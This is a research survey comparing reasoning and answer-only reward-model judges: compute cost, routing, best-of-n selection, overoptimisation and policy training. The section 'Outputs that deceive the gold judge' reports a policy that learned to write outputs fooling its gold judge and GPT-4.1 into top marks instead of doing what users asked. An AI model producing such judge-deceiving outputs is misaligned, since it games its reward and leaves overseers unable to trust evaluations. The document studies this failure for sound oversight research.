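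Reasoning increases measured computation sixfold in one study and about twofold in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts. Zhang and colleagues count the tokens used during generation, while Jayarao and colleagues count arithmetic operations, including those used to read the prompt and both replies. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 tokens and then writes either a 100-token explanation or 600 tokens of reasoning. With reasoning, it writes six times as many tokens, but the total it processes rises only from 1,100 to 1,600, or to about 1.5 times as many.

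Neither count measures how long the judge takes. Hardware can read 1,000 tokens in parallel, but the judge has to write its tokens one after another. On two H100 processors, Jiao and colleagues timed a scalar reward model with seven billion parameters, InternLM2-7B-Reward, at 0.015 seconds per judgement. A version of RM-R1 with about the same number of parameters took 5.1 seconds, about 340 times as long. Both models averaged 73.9% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark that covers 49 real-world scenarios. So how much of a burden the reasoning is depends on whether a developer pays for electricity, pays per generated token or is waiting for a verdict.

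Jayarao and colleagues also tried other ways to use more computation with the 4-billion-parameter model. Reasoning raised its average over the four categories by 10.5 points with 1.8 times the computation. Seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points with about eight times the computation, and three votes added less than one point with three times. A reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about six points with 1.4 times the computation, though that figure can't include the computation Claude used to write the answer.

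For safety, a rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for reasoning, and took less computation. The rubrics defined a correct refusal and penalised refusals of harmless requests. A judge can count words or redo a calculation by reasoning alone, but it can't work out a developer's safety policy that way.

Reasoning also made the verdicts more stable. When the researchers swapped the order of the replies, the 4-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without. When they made the worse reply longer, consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without. There were small exceptions, such as difficult chat, where telling the judge who had supposedly written a reply affected its verdicts slightly more when it reasoned.

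### Training changes the comparison

The Qwen3 models in these two studies had no specific training as judges. This may favour reasoning, because the models had learned to solve problems by writing at length, and checking a solution uses the same skill. A model trained to give verdicts directly is a stronger baseline. In the *Reward Reasoning Model* experiments, which trained both judges on the same comparisons, the reasoning judge scored four points lower than the direct judge on difficult chat, whereas reasoning improved the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score by almost nineteen points.

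Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one model to judge in two modes. In fast mode, it answers A or B with its first token. In slow mode, it reasons before answering. They trained both modes on a set of 20,000 comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model also built on Qwen3-8B, is useful to set beside the two modes because its developers trained it on at least 20 million comparisons.

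| Judge built on Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, no reasoning | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
| Slow mode, with reasoning | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 83.2% |

With little training data, reasoning added 6.6 points. With a thousand times as much data, the scalar model closed most of the gap and scored higher on two of the three benchmarks, though it remained well behind on RM-Bench. At four billion parameters, slow mode scored 81.5% and the scalar model 81.4%. Reasoning thus seems to substitute partly for a very large set of comparisons. Which costs less depends on how often the judge will run, since a developer pays for data once and for reasoning at every judgement.

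A wider set of models gives a less controlled picture. Jiao and colleagues list results for older scalar models, for published reasoning judges and for their own BR-RM. These are the scores on RM-Bench by subject, and on its hard level:

| Judge | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Hard level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B, scalar | 66.3% | 65.6% | 56.8% | 94.8% | 44.8% |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 73.7% | 91.9% | 75.0% | 95.3% | 76.3% |
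| BR-RM, 14B, reasoning | 77.3% | 92.6% | 79.8% | 93.7% | 77.6% |

The lead is again large in mathematics and code and close to zero in safety. But INF-ORM is built on Llama 3.1, while the other two are built on newer Qwen models whose earlier training included much more mathematical reasoning, so the whole gap can't be attributed to explicit reasoning. The list also leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which would have been the strongest scalar model in it.

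Like the small versions of RM-R1, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge JudgeLRM trailed a scalar model of similar size. It averaged 64.3% over the three benchmarks that Jiao and colleagues used, about 13 points below Skywork-Reward. Jiao and colleagues conclude that reasoning clearly helps only above 14 billion parameters. Their own results count against a fixed threshold, because the 8-billion-parameter version of BR-RM averaged 82.6% and beat every older judge in the list. That version started from Qwen3-8B, which could already reason well. The quality of the starting model and the training data probably matters more than size.

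More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy either. BR-RM reasons in two turns. In the first, it picks the one to three criteria that matter most for the pair, such as logical reasoning or safety, and notes possible faults. In the second, it examines the replies again with those faults in mind. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 84.2% with two turns and 83.3% when they were merged into one. Accuracy fell when the researchers added a third and a fourth turn, and they suspect the judge began to invent errors.

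A side result raises doubts about how much of the text is necessary. Training penalizes BR-RM for departing from the required format. Without that penalty, the model learned to skip reasoning steps and write very little before its verdict, yet its average score fell by only 0.9 points at 14 billion parameters and 0.5 at eight billion. Jiao and colleagues don't report how often it skipped steps, so the result is only suggestive.

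### Choosing among candidates on a fixed budget

The cost of judging multiplies when a developer uses best-of-n sampling, because the judge has to assess every candidate. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a simple formula for the case where one model both solves the problem and checks the solutions:

$$C(S,V) = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

$S$ is the number of solutions, $V$ is the number of written checks per solution, and $\lambda$ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Computation is measured in units of one generated solution. Eight solutions with four checks each take 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 units if $\lambda = 1$, and 8 × (1 + 2 × 4) = 72 units if $\lambda = 2$, the value the researchers use for their trained verifier.

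A scalar reward model needs the same eight solutions and then eight short passes to score them. The formula would count this as 8 because it ignores reading, but reading a solution takes about as many arithmetic operations as generating one of the same length. With a scalar model the size of the policy, the total is closer to 16. If the judge reads each solution once and reuses that work for all four checks, the total for the written checks is 48 or 80. The written checks therefore still take three to five times as much computation as the scalar model, and the ratio for waiting time is larger.

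Singhi and colleagues compared written checks with an even simpler method, majority voting, which generates many solutions and takes the most common final answer. Earlier studies had compared the two at an equal number of solutions. By that measure, a trained Llama-3.1-8B verifier with 32 checks per solution matched voting while using a quarter as many solutions. But this measure omits the computation used for the checks. If one solution takes one unit of computation and each check takes two, voting with 64 solutions takes 64 units, while 16 solutions with 32 checks each take 16 × (1 + 32 × 2) = 1,040 units, about sixteen times as much.

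When both methods used the same small or medium amount of computation, voting was more accurate than the verifier. On a sample of 128 competition problems, the verifier used up to eight times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat the best voting result by 3.8%. Voting stops improving at around 128 solutions, so written checks are worthwhile only for a developer who already generates that many. The checks helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30%, probably because only a minority of solutions to a hard problem tend to reach the right answer. Singhi and colleagues also found that as the computation budget grows, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks.

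This experiment doesn't test scalar scores, because voting isn't a reward model. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, October 2025) tested implicit scorers in the same role. Such a scorer could do worse than written checks when used alone, but when combined with voting it beat them at a fixed compute budget, by up to 15.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

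One way to combine voting with reward model scores is to weight each solution's vote by its score. If five solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while three give 15 and score 0.6 each, a plain vote chooses 12, but the weighted vote chooses 15 by 1.8 to 1.0.

Together, the two studies favour voting with implicit scores when an ordinary amount of computation is available, and written checks when the amount is very large. These findings apply only where solutions end in short answers that a program can compare. Forty-page proofs can't be put to a majority vote, so a judge has to assess each one in some other way.

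### Reasoning only where it helps

Reasoning changes the verdict on only some pairs, so a developer can save computation by using it only on those. The component that selects them is called a router. The simplest method, asking the judge whether it needs to reason, doesn't work. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with the Qwen3 models, the answer was yes for more than 99% of pairs.

Their own router, RACER, learns from experience instead. They ran the judge in both modes on 40,000 labelled pairs and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. A small network then learned to decide from numerical summaries of the prompt and the two replies, with the aim of getting as many verdicts right as possible within an average budget. Leaving out one refinement, and in different notation, the best possible router chooses reasoning with these odds:

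$$\frac{P(\text{reason})}{P(\text{don't reason})} = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta a - q\,\Delta c}{\eta}\right)$$

$\Delta a$ is how much reasoning raises the chance of a correct verdict, $\Delta c$ is the extra computation it uses, and $q$ is the weight on computation, which training raises whenever the router uses too much. Because the constant $\eta$ is small, the choice is nearly all-or-nothing unless $\Delta a$ is close to $q\,\Delta c$. If $q$ is 0.03 and $\Delta c$ is 5, reasoning has to raise the chance of a correct verdict by more than 0.15. The router would therefore favor reasoning for a mathematics pair where it adds 0.3 but not for a chat pair where it adds 0.02.

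The refinement prepares the router for new kinds of pairs by giving more weight to the training cases it handles badly. In the main experiments, a wrong verdict counted about 2.7 times as much as a right one. A second version gives more weight to cases that use more computation. It stayed within the computation budget when new pairs needed longer reasoning than the training pairs, but lost some accuracy.

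Zhang and colleagues also tested RACER on a pair of Llama models, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B judged with reasoning and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged without it:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.00 |
| Reason on random pairs | 73.0% | 2.44 |
| RACER, budget of 2 | 79.4% | 2.05 |
| RACER, budget of 3 | 80.9% | 2.89 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.12 |

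With a budget of 2, which it slightly exceeded, RACER used half as much computation as reasoning every time and was half a point less accurate. With a budget of 3, it was more accurate than reasoning every time, which is possible because reasoning makes some verdicts worse. The random strategy reasoned about as often as RACER did with a budget of 2 but used more computation, so RACER must have chosen pairs that needed shorter reasoning. RACER's lead over three earlier routers was smaller, at about one point or less on the Qwen3 models.

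The Fast-Slow model needs no separate router, because it relies on its own confidence. It always gives a fast verdict first, and then computes two measures:

$$C^I = |p(A) - p(B)|, \qquad C^T = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t} \ln p(t)$$

The first measure is the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts. If the model gives A 0.55 and B 0.43, the gap is only 0.12. The second measure covers the $k$ most likely tokens other than A and B, and it falls when the model gives more probability to these irrelevant tokens. The model reasons only if both measures are below a threshold, which Wu and colleagues set at the average for training pairs that the model had judged correctly.

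With a router, the 8-billion-parameter model used 22.5% fewer tokens than when it always reasoned, and its average accuracy changed by no more than about 0.1 points. The saving was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where most pairs are hard. A router therefore can't save much on difficult material, where scalable oversight would need the savings.

The reward model and the reasoning model can also be separate. A system by Xu and others measures the uncertainty of a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B and uses the much larger DeepSeek-R1 only when that uncertainty is high. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, this system scored 91.6% on RewardBench and 81.9% on RM-Bench at its best setting, below the 92.0% and 87.9% of their own Fast-Slow model.

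### When the router misses a hard case

If a router misclassifies a hard case as easy, the fast verdict stands. Suppose the judge compares the 23-word salty-sea reply, which claims to have "exactly twenty words", with a plainer reply that really has twenty. If the false claim leads the fast mode to give the first reply a probability of 0.95, the probabilities of the two verdicts differ by about 0.9. Because the gap is so large, the model skips the reasoning and doesn't count the words, which would have revealed the error.

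On benchmarks, such misses lower overall accuracy only slightly. The 8-billion-parameter Fast-Slow model scored 80.3% on RM-Bench in fast mode, 88.2% when it always reasoned and 87.9% with its confidence rule, so the rule kept nearly all the gain from reasoning. This is a net figure, though, and some confident mistakes may have been offset by pairs where reasoning would have changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

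Confidence is a good guide only if the judge tends to be unsure when it is wrong. INF-ORM's score of 44.8% on the hard level of RM-Bench suggests that this isn't always the case. A judge that was merely unsure about those pairs would have scored about 50%, so the lower score means that elaborate style biased INF-ORM towards the wrong reply. However, the benchmark doesn't record how confident INF-ORM was.

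RACER doesn't depend on the judge's confidence, but it has a similar weakness. It protects against new material by reweighting the pairs in its training set, which can't help with a kind of pair that the set doesn't contain. A policy in training may well produce one. If a trick earns a high score from the fast mode without triggering reasoning, training rewards the policy for repeating it.

A developer can look for these misses by rerunning a random sample of fast verdicts with reasoning. If one fast verdict in 200 is wrong in a way that reasoning would correct, a sample of 1,000 should contain about five. Routing also leaves overseers with no written reasons to examine for the judge's highest-confidence verdicts, a drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure.

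### What developers say they use

Developers disclose only part of what they do, and the technical reports that describe their judges show no standard choice. Moonshot AI's January 2025 report on Kimi k1.5 has the most direct comparison. The company trained a scalar reward model and a reasoning one to check mathematical answers against a reference, using about 800,000 examples for each. In manual spot checks, accuracy was about 84.4% for the scalar model and 98.5% for the reasoning model. Moonshot used the reasoning model in training.

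For open-ended replies, where the benchmarks show the least benefit from reasoning, Alibaba reported using a scalar reward model and DeepSeek a generative one. Alibaba's May 2025 report on Qwen3 describes three kinds of reward for general tasks: fixed rules for what a program can check, a language model that grades replies against a reference answer where there is one, and a scalar reward model trained on human preferences for the rest. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks and, for general tasks, a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt.

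## Training a language model against each kind of judge

Developers usually have to choose a judge for training by its benchmark accuracy. Written reasoning improves that accuracy a lot on mathematics and code, and less on most other tasks. Two 2026 studies trained policies against both kinds of judge to see whether the more accurate judge also gives the better training signal. One found a large advantage for reasoning judges, while the other usually found an advantage for judges that answer directly. Both measured success with a gold judge, a method that goes back to a 2022 experiment.

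### The first gold judge

Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter reward model instead of people as the gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller scalar reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, and simple formulas describe its course. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. The gains in gold score from best-of-n sampling and from reinforcement learning are then roughly

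$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. If best-of-n sampling has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2 and returns to zero when $d$ is 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes when the developer chooses among about 150 replies, and choosing among more makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

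Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. The larger of two policies didn't overoptimise more than the smaller one, which surprised the researchers.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of comparison data to this picture. Its theory treats optimisation as picking from random draws. If the quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ replies beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. For a policy with KL divergence $K$ from its starting point and a judge that learned from $M$ comparisons, the expected gain can't exceed

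$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies and, in this model, provide no information about any others. Once $K$ exceeds that term, further drift can't raise the ceiling, and more data raises it very slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

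The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and scalar proxies with up to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of $M$, as predicted, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments used the proxies only to select or reweight existing replies, so the result may not hold when a policy learns to write new ones.

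### Reasoning judges and high gold scores

All of these proxies were scalar reward models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) used the same design to compare answer-only judges with reasoning judges. Its gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The gold judge scored replies to general user requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict those scores from about 164,000 examples.

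The answer-only judges learned to give the mark directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's full written reasoning and marks. They were then trained using GRPO, with a reward that fell with the square of the error, so a judge that gave 6 when the gold mark was 8 received a reward of $1 - 4/81$, or about 0.95. This second stage mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% of the total to under 1%.

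Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B were then trained as policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps, with the judge's expected mark as the reward. By the end, nearly every policy scored close to the maximum of 9 from the judge it was trained against.

When the model was trained against answer-only judges of any size, the gold judge's scores on 1,000 new prompts rose, peaked and then fell sharply. Larger answer-only judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with the largest one didn't help at any of the four strengths tried. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, still led to overoptimisation, though less severely than its answer-only counterpart.

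### Outputs that deceive the gold judge

Liu and colleagues read the outputs to find out why the scores had jumped. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge no longer did what users asked and had learned to write outputs that deceived the gold judge into giving top marks. It did this consistently across more than 100 examples. In one published example, the gold judge accepts the output's false claims in its written reasoning, concludes that nothing adversarial is present, and gives the output a 9.

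After a preliminary experiment, the researchers had expected attempts of this kind. From the start, they instructed the judges to check for outputs written to win a high score and to treat them as very poor. They later rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this particular deception, but the gold judge was still deceived.

The same outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with a baseline's on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the public benchmark of difficult user requests. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing questions, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%, but only 39.1% on the "hard prompt" questions, which include software and mathematics problems. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level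 with OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same Llama generation scored 8.2%. The Qwen policies did worse than the Llama policies on this benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail once policies began to manipulate the judge, which they thought models of the time couldn't do. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024. It only received higher rewards for outputs that its judge scored highly, and nobody trained it to deceive.

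Low gold scores are therefore more reliable than high ones in this experiment. Scores fell when policies were trained with answer-only judges, which is good evidence that those policies got worse, since training gives a policy no incentive to make the gold judge underrate it. The rise with reasoning judges isn't evidence of improvement, at least after the jump. Some of the slow early rise may have been real improvement, but Liu and colleagues don't report when the deception began.

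The reasoning judges' failure may be more dangerous for oversight. A developer who used a stronger model to check a policy trained against an answer-only judge would have seen the score fall and could have stopped training. The same check on the policy trained against a reasoning judge would have shown steady progress, and so would a popular benchmark.

### What the high gold scores depended on

The gold scores don't measure quality, but comparing the judges helps explain why they rose. The table lists the judges in order of their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of 738 replies, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

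| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | In between |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell |

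A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed replies poorly predicted training results. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less than the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge did, yet policies trained against the reasoning judge received far higher gold scores.

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning made the clearest difference. Liu and colleagues trained two reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without showing them that reasoning. Policies trained against these judges overoptimised much like those trained against answer-only judges. Lower accuracy can't be the whole reason, because the 8-billion-parameter judge without imitation agreed with the gold judge as often as the successful 4-billion-parameter judge did.

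The judge that used rubrics also had help from the gold judge, which wrote a list of criteria for every prompt. The rubrics made it the most accurate judge in the table, but having the gold judge's criteria was evidently not enough to stop the overoptimisation.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning by having the gold judge reason briefly, moderately or at length, and training 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate each version. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Longer reasoning led to higher gold scores, although the judge with the shortest reasoning also learned from fewer examples, 125,000 instead of about 165,000. Since each judge copied a different version of the gold judge's reasoning, the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of closer imitation. Training against an ordinary Qwen3-4B, which reasoned but had not been trained as a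 judge, raised the gold score only slightly.

The same difference appeared when the judges compared pairs of replies instead of scoring them individually. The policy wrote eight replies to each prompt, and each reply's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. The reasoning judge was more accurate, at 94.8% against 90.0%, and only the policy trained against it achieved a high gold score in training. But with 28 pairs to compare per prompt, training took about six times as long as with individual scoring.

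Even with single scores, the reasoning judge needed as much hardware as the policy. A full run took about 120 hours on 64 A100 GPUs, 32 of which ran only the judge.

These results suggest that the small judges learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a reward from an AI judge inherits the blind spots of the model that supervised it. The salty-sea reply shows how this could produce high gold scores. If an answer-only judge rewards the false claim about the word count, the policy learns to make it, but a gold judge that counts the words marks the reply down. If a reasoning judge has learned to count from the gold judge, the false claim no longer works, and the policy has to find a trick that fools both judges. This account fits the imitation results, but Liu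 and colleagues didn't test whether the judges without imitation would have resisted the deceptive outputs.

### Answer-only judges ahead in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) reported nearly the opposite result in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Two of them had worked with Mahan on the 2024 paper that trained early reasoning judges. The 2026 study used short stories, where no program can check the output. Its gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit to pick the one with more votes. The judge answered without writing any reasons and picked correctly in 79% of new pairs.

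The gold judge then labelled about 22,000 more pairs, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from these labels. The answer-only judges learned to predict the verdict directly, while GRPO trained the reasoning judges by rewarding correct verdicts. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on new pairs of human-written stories.

The policies were also Qwen3 models, trained with online direct preference optimisation, which generates new comparisons as the policy changes. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared them in both orders. Pairs were left out of training if the two verdicts contradicted each other. The main runs lasted about 460 steps.

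Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with others, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A lead of $\Delta$ points means an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy | 95% interval |
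|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, so the gold judge would prefer the answer-only judge's policy about 67% of the time. Three of the eight intervals include zero. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because each policy comes from a single training run and the intervals don't account for variation between runs.

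Using a larger judge generally improved the policy, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. This trend was more consistent for answer-only judges than for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a slightly higher peak than the 14-billion-parameter one.

The policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60. A separate comparison, with its own rating scale, found clear overoptimisation when the policy and the reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Larger policies declined sooner with a reasoning judge, whereas policy size had made little difference in 2022. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around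 step 320.

More training could make a reasoning judge less useful even as its accuracy improved. The researchers saved one judge at several stages of its training and trained a policy with each version. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy than the 300-step version.

Raychev and colleagues point out that accuracy counts a judge's mistakes but ignores their direction. Let $m$ be the amount by which training has favoured the better story of a pair over the worse one, measured as the difference between their log probabilities relative to the reference model. If the judge picks the wrong story, the gradient of the training loss changes by

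$$\beta\,\nabla m$$

where $\beta$ is the constant from direct preference optimisation. This quantity differs from pair to pair. Suppose two judges are both wrong on 17% of pairs. If one judge's mistakes are scattered, they partly cancel out, but if the other's mistakes all favour stories with a twist ending, they add up and the policy learns to end every story with a twist. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation, since they didn't save the data needed to test it.

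A high gold rating didn't guarantee good writing here either. When a policy and an answer-only judge of 4 billion parameters produced their highest-rated stories, 94% of the stories began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also showed 80 pairs of stories to a different Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It chose the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42 pairs, close to an even split. They call this check inconclusive and limit their claim to ratings by their own gold judge.

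### Selection with known answers

Questions with known answers avoid the trouble with gold judges. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, tested judges on such questions in mathematics, code and science. Three language models wrote 64 answers to each question, and a judge picked one. The implicit scorers chose among all 64. The reasoning judges, which were ordinary reasoning models with no training as judges, chose among only eight, to keep total computation similar. The reasoning judges still picked better answers, by 4.3% to 6.6%.

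For code, overoptimisation of the implicit scorers became severe as the number of candidates grew. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many of these scorers had trained only on mathematics, so the problem may reflect their training data more than the lack of written reasoning. They conclude that reasoning judges are less prone to overoptimisation, but the two kinds of judge were tested under different amounts of optimisation pressure. By the best-of-n formula, choosing among eight answers gives a KL divergence of about 1.2, and choosing among 64 gives about 3.2.

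Either figure represents mild pressure compared with a long training run. When a judge only selects among responses, the policy can't develop a deception over hundreds of steps, as the Llama policy did. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning judges choose well among honest attempts at checkable problems, but it doesn't show how well they would judge a policy trained on their verdicts.

### Why the results conflict

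The two studies that trained policies differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
| Gold judge | Reasons before its verdict | Answers directly |
| Training of reasoning judges | Imitation of the gold judge, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Training of policies | GRPO | Online direct preference optimisation |
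| Length of policy training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Ratings compared | The whole run, including its end | The peak and the five best checkpoints |
| Better judges by gold score | Reasoning | Usually answer-only |

The best-supported explanation is that only Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. When they left this step out, their reasoning judges failed, as did those in the creative-writing study. The studies therefore agree about reasoning judges that learn from verdicts alone.

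Raychev and colleagues couldn't have added the same step, because their gold judge writes no reasoning. They did train one 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B, but it reached only 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for GRPO. Qwen3-32B hadn't learned the gold judge's preferences, so a judge that imitated it was unlikely to learn them either.

Imitation can't explain why the answer-only judges did so well with stories. In each study, the best judges gave their verdicts in the same way as the gold judge. Perhaps a small judge that resembles the gold judge shares more of its mistakes, so a policy that exploits those mistakes gets high marks from both. Raychev and colleagues similarly suspect that, on unfamiliar stories, trained judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from, which answer-only judges may have in common. The deceived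 gold judge in the other study shows that shared mistakes can raise gold scores, but the idea that they explain the ranking of the judges is conjecture. The check with the 235-billion-parameter model doesn't settle the matter, because that model was also a Qwen3 model that answered directly.

Training length might also matter, though this is also conjecture. With Liu's reasoning judges, gold scores jumped only after 700 steps, and the creative-writing runs ended well before that. Longer runs might have shown a collapse with answer-only judges or a late rise with reasoning judges. However, the steps aren't equivalent, because the algorithms and batch sizes differ.

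The choice of checkpoint doesn't explain the answer-only judges' lead in creative writing. Comparing the policies at the end of training instead of at their peaks would have widened the average lead from 126 points to nearly 200. In Liu's study, stopping each policy at its peak would have made the answer-only judges look better, because the scores of policies trained against them fell so far afterwards.

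Liu's pairwise experiment is evidence that reasoning judges don't do worse simply because they compare pairs instead of giving marks. Nobody has tested whether the training algorithm or the subject makes a difference. Online direct preference optimisation skips pairs on which the judge contradicts itself, which may protect a policy from some of an answer-only judge's errors. Written reasoning may be less useful for judging stories than for checking instructions, but it still made the judges more accurate on human-written stories, so the problem would have to arise only with the policy's own stories.

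The creative-writing study also trained its two kinds of judge differently. The answer-only judges learned directly from labels and the reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning, so the difference in policy ratings could come from the training method instead of the reasoning. Training an answer-only judge with GRPO would help separate the two effects.

An experiment to decide between these explanations would need two gold judges built from the same model, one that reasons and one that answers directly. Both would label the same pairs, and the small judges would learn only from pairs on which the gold judges agree. The small judges would be of four kinds: answer-only judges trained on labels, answer-only judges trained with GRPO, reasoning judges trained with GRPO, and reasoning judges that first imitate the reasoning gold judge. Policies would then train against each kind for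 1,200 steps with both algorithms, on stories and on general requests. Both gold judges would rate the outputs at matched steps, as would people who didn't know which judge had trained which policy.

If each gold judge preferred the policies trained by judges like itself, that resemblance would explain the conflict. If both gold judges and the human raters preferred the same policies, the difference between the small judges would be real, and the remaining comparisons would show whether it came from imitation, the training method, the algorithm or the subject. The human ratings are essential because a policy's outputs could mislead both gold judges. Neither study collected any, although people can judge short stories and answers to everyday requests without help.

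## Whether the written reasons explain the verdict

In Liu and colleagues' training experiment, the gold judge gave a deceptive policy top marks and wrote reasons for them. So an overseer has to ask what a judge's reasons are evidence of before relying on them.

### True, apt and faithful

A stated reason can be true of the output. It can also be apt, meaning a careful person judging the same output would cite it, and faithful, meaning it helped produce the verdict.

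A written reason can easily have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a judge rejects the salty-sea reply, which has 23 words instead of twenty. "The opening phrase is clumsy" is true but not apt, since a careful person would object to the length first. "It runs to 31 words" is false, although the miscount may well have produced the verdict. "It runs to 23 words" is both true and apt, but it is unfaithful if the clumsy opening lowered the mark and the judge would have rejected a twenty-word version too.

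An overseer can check whether a reason is true by reading the output, and whether it is apt by asking other people for their reasons. Faithfulness is harder to check because a faithful reason and an unfaithful one can have the same wording.

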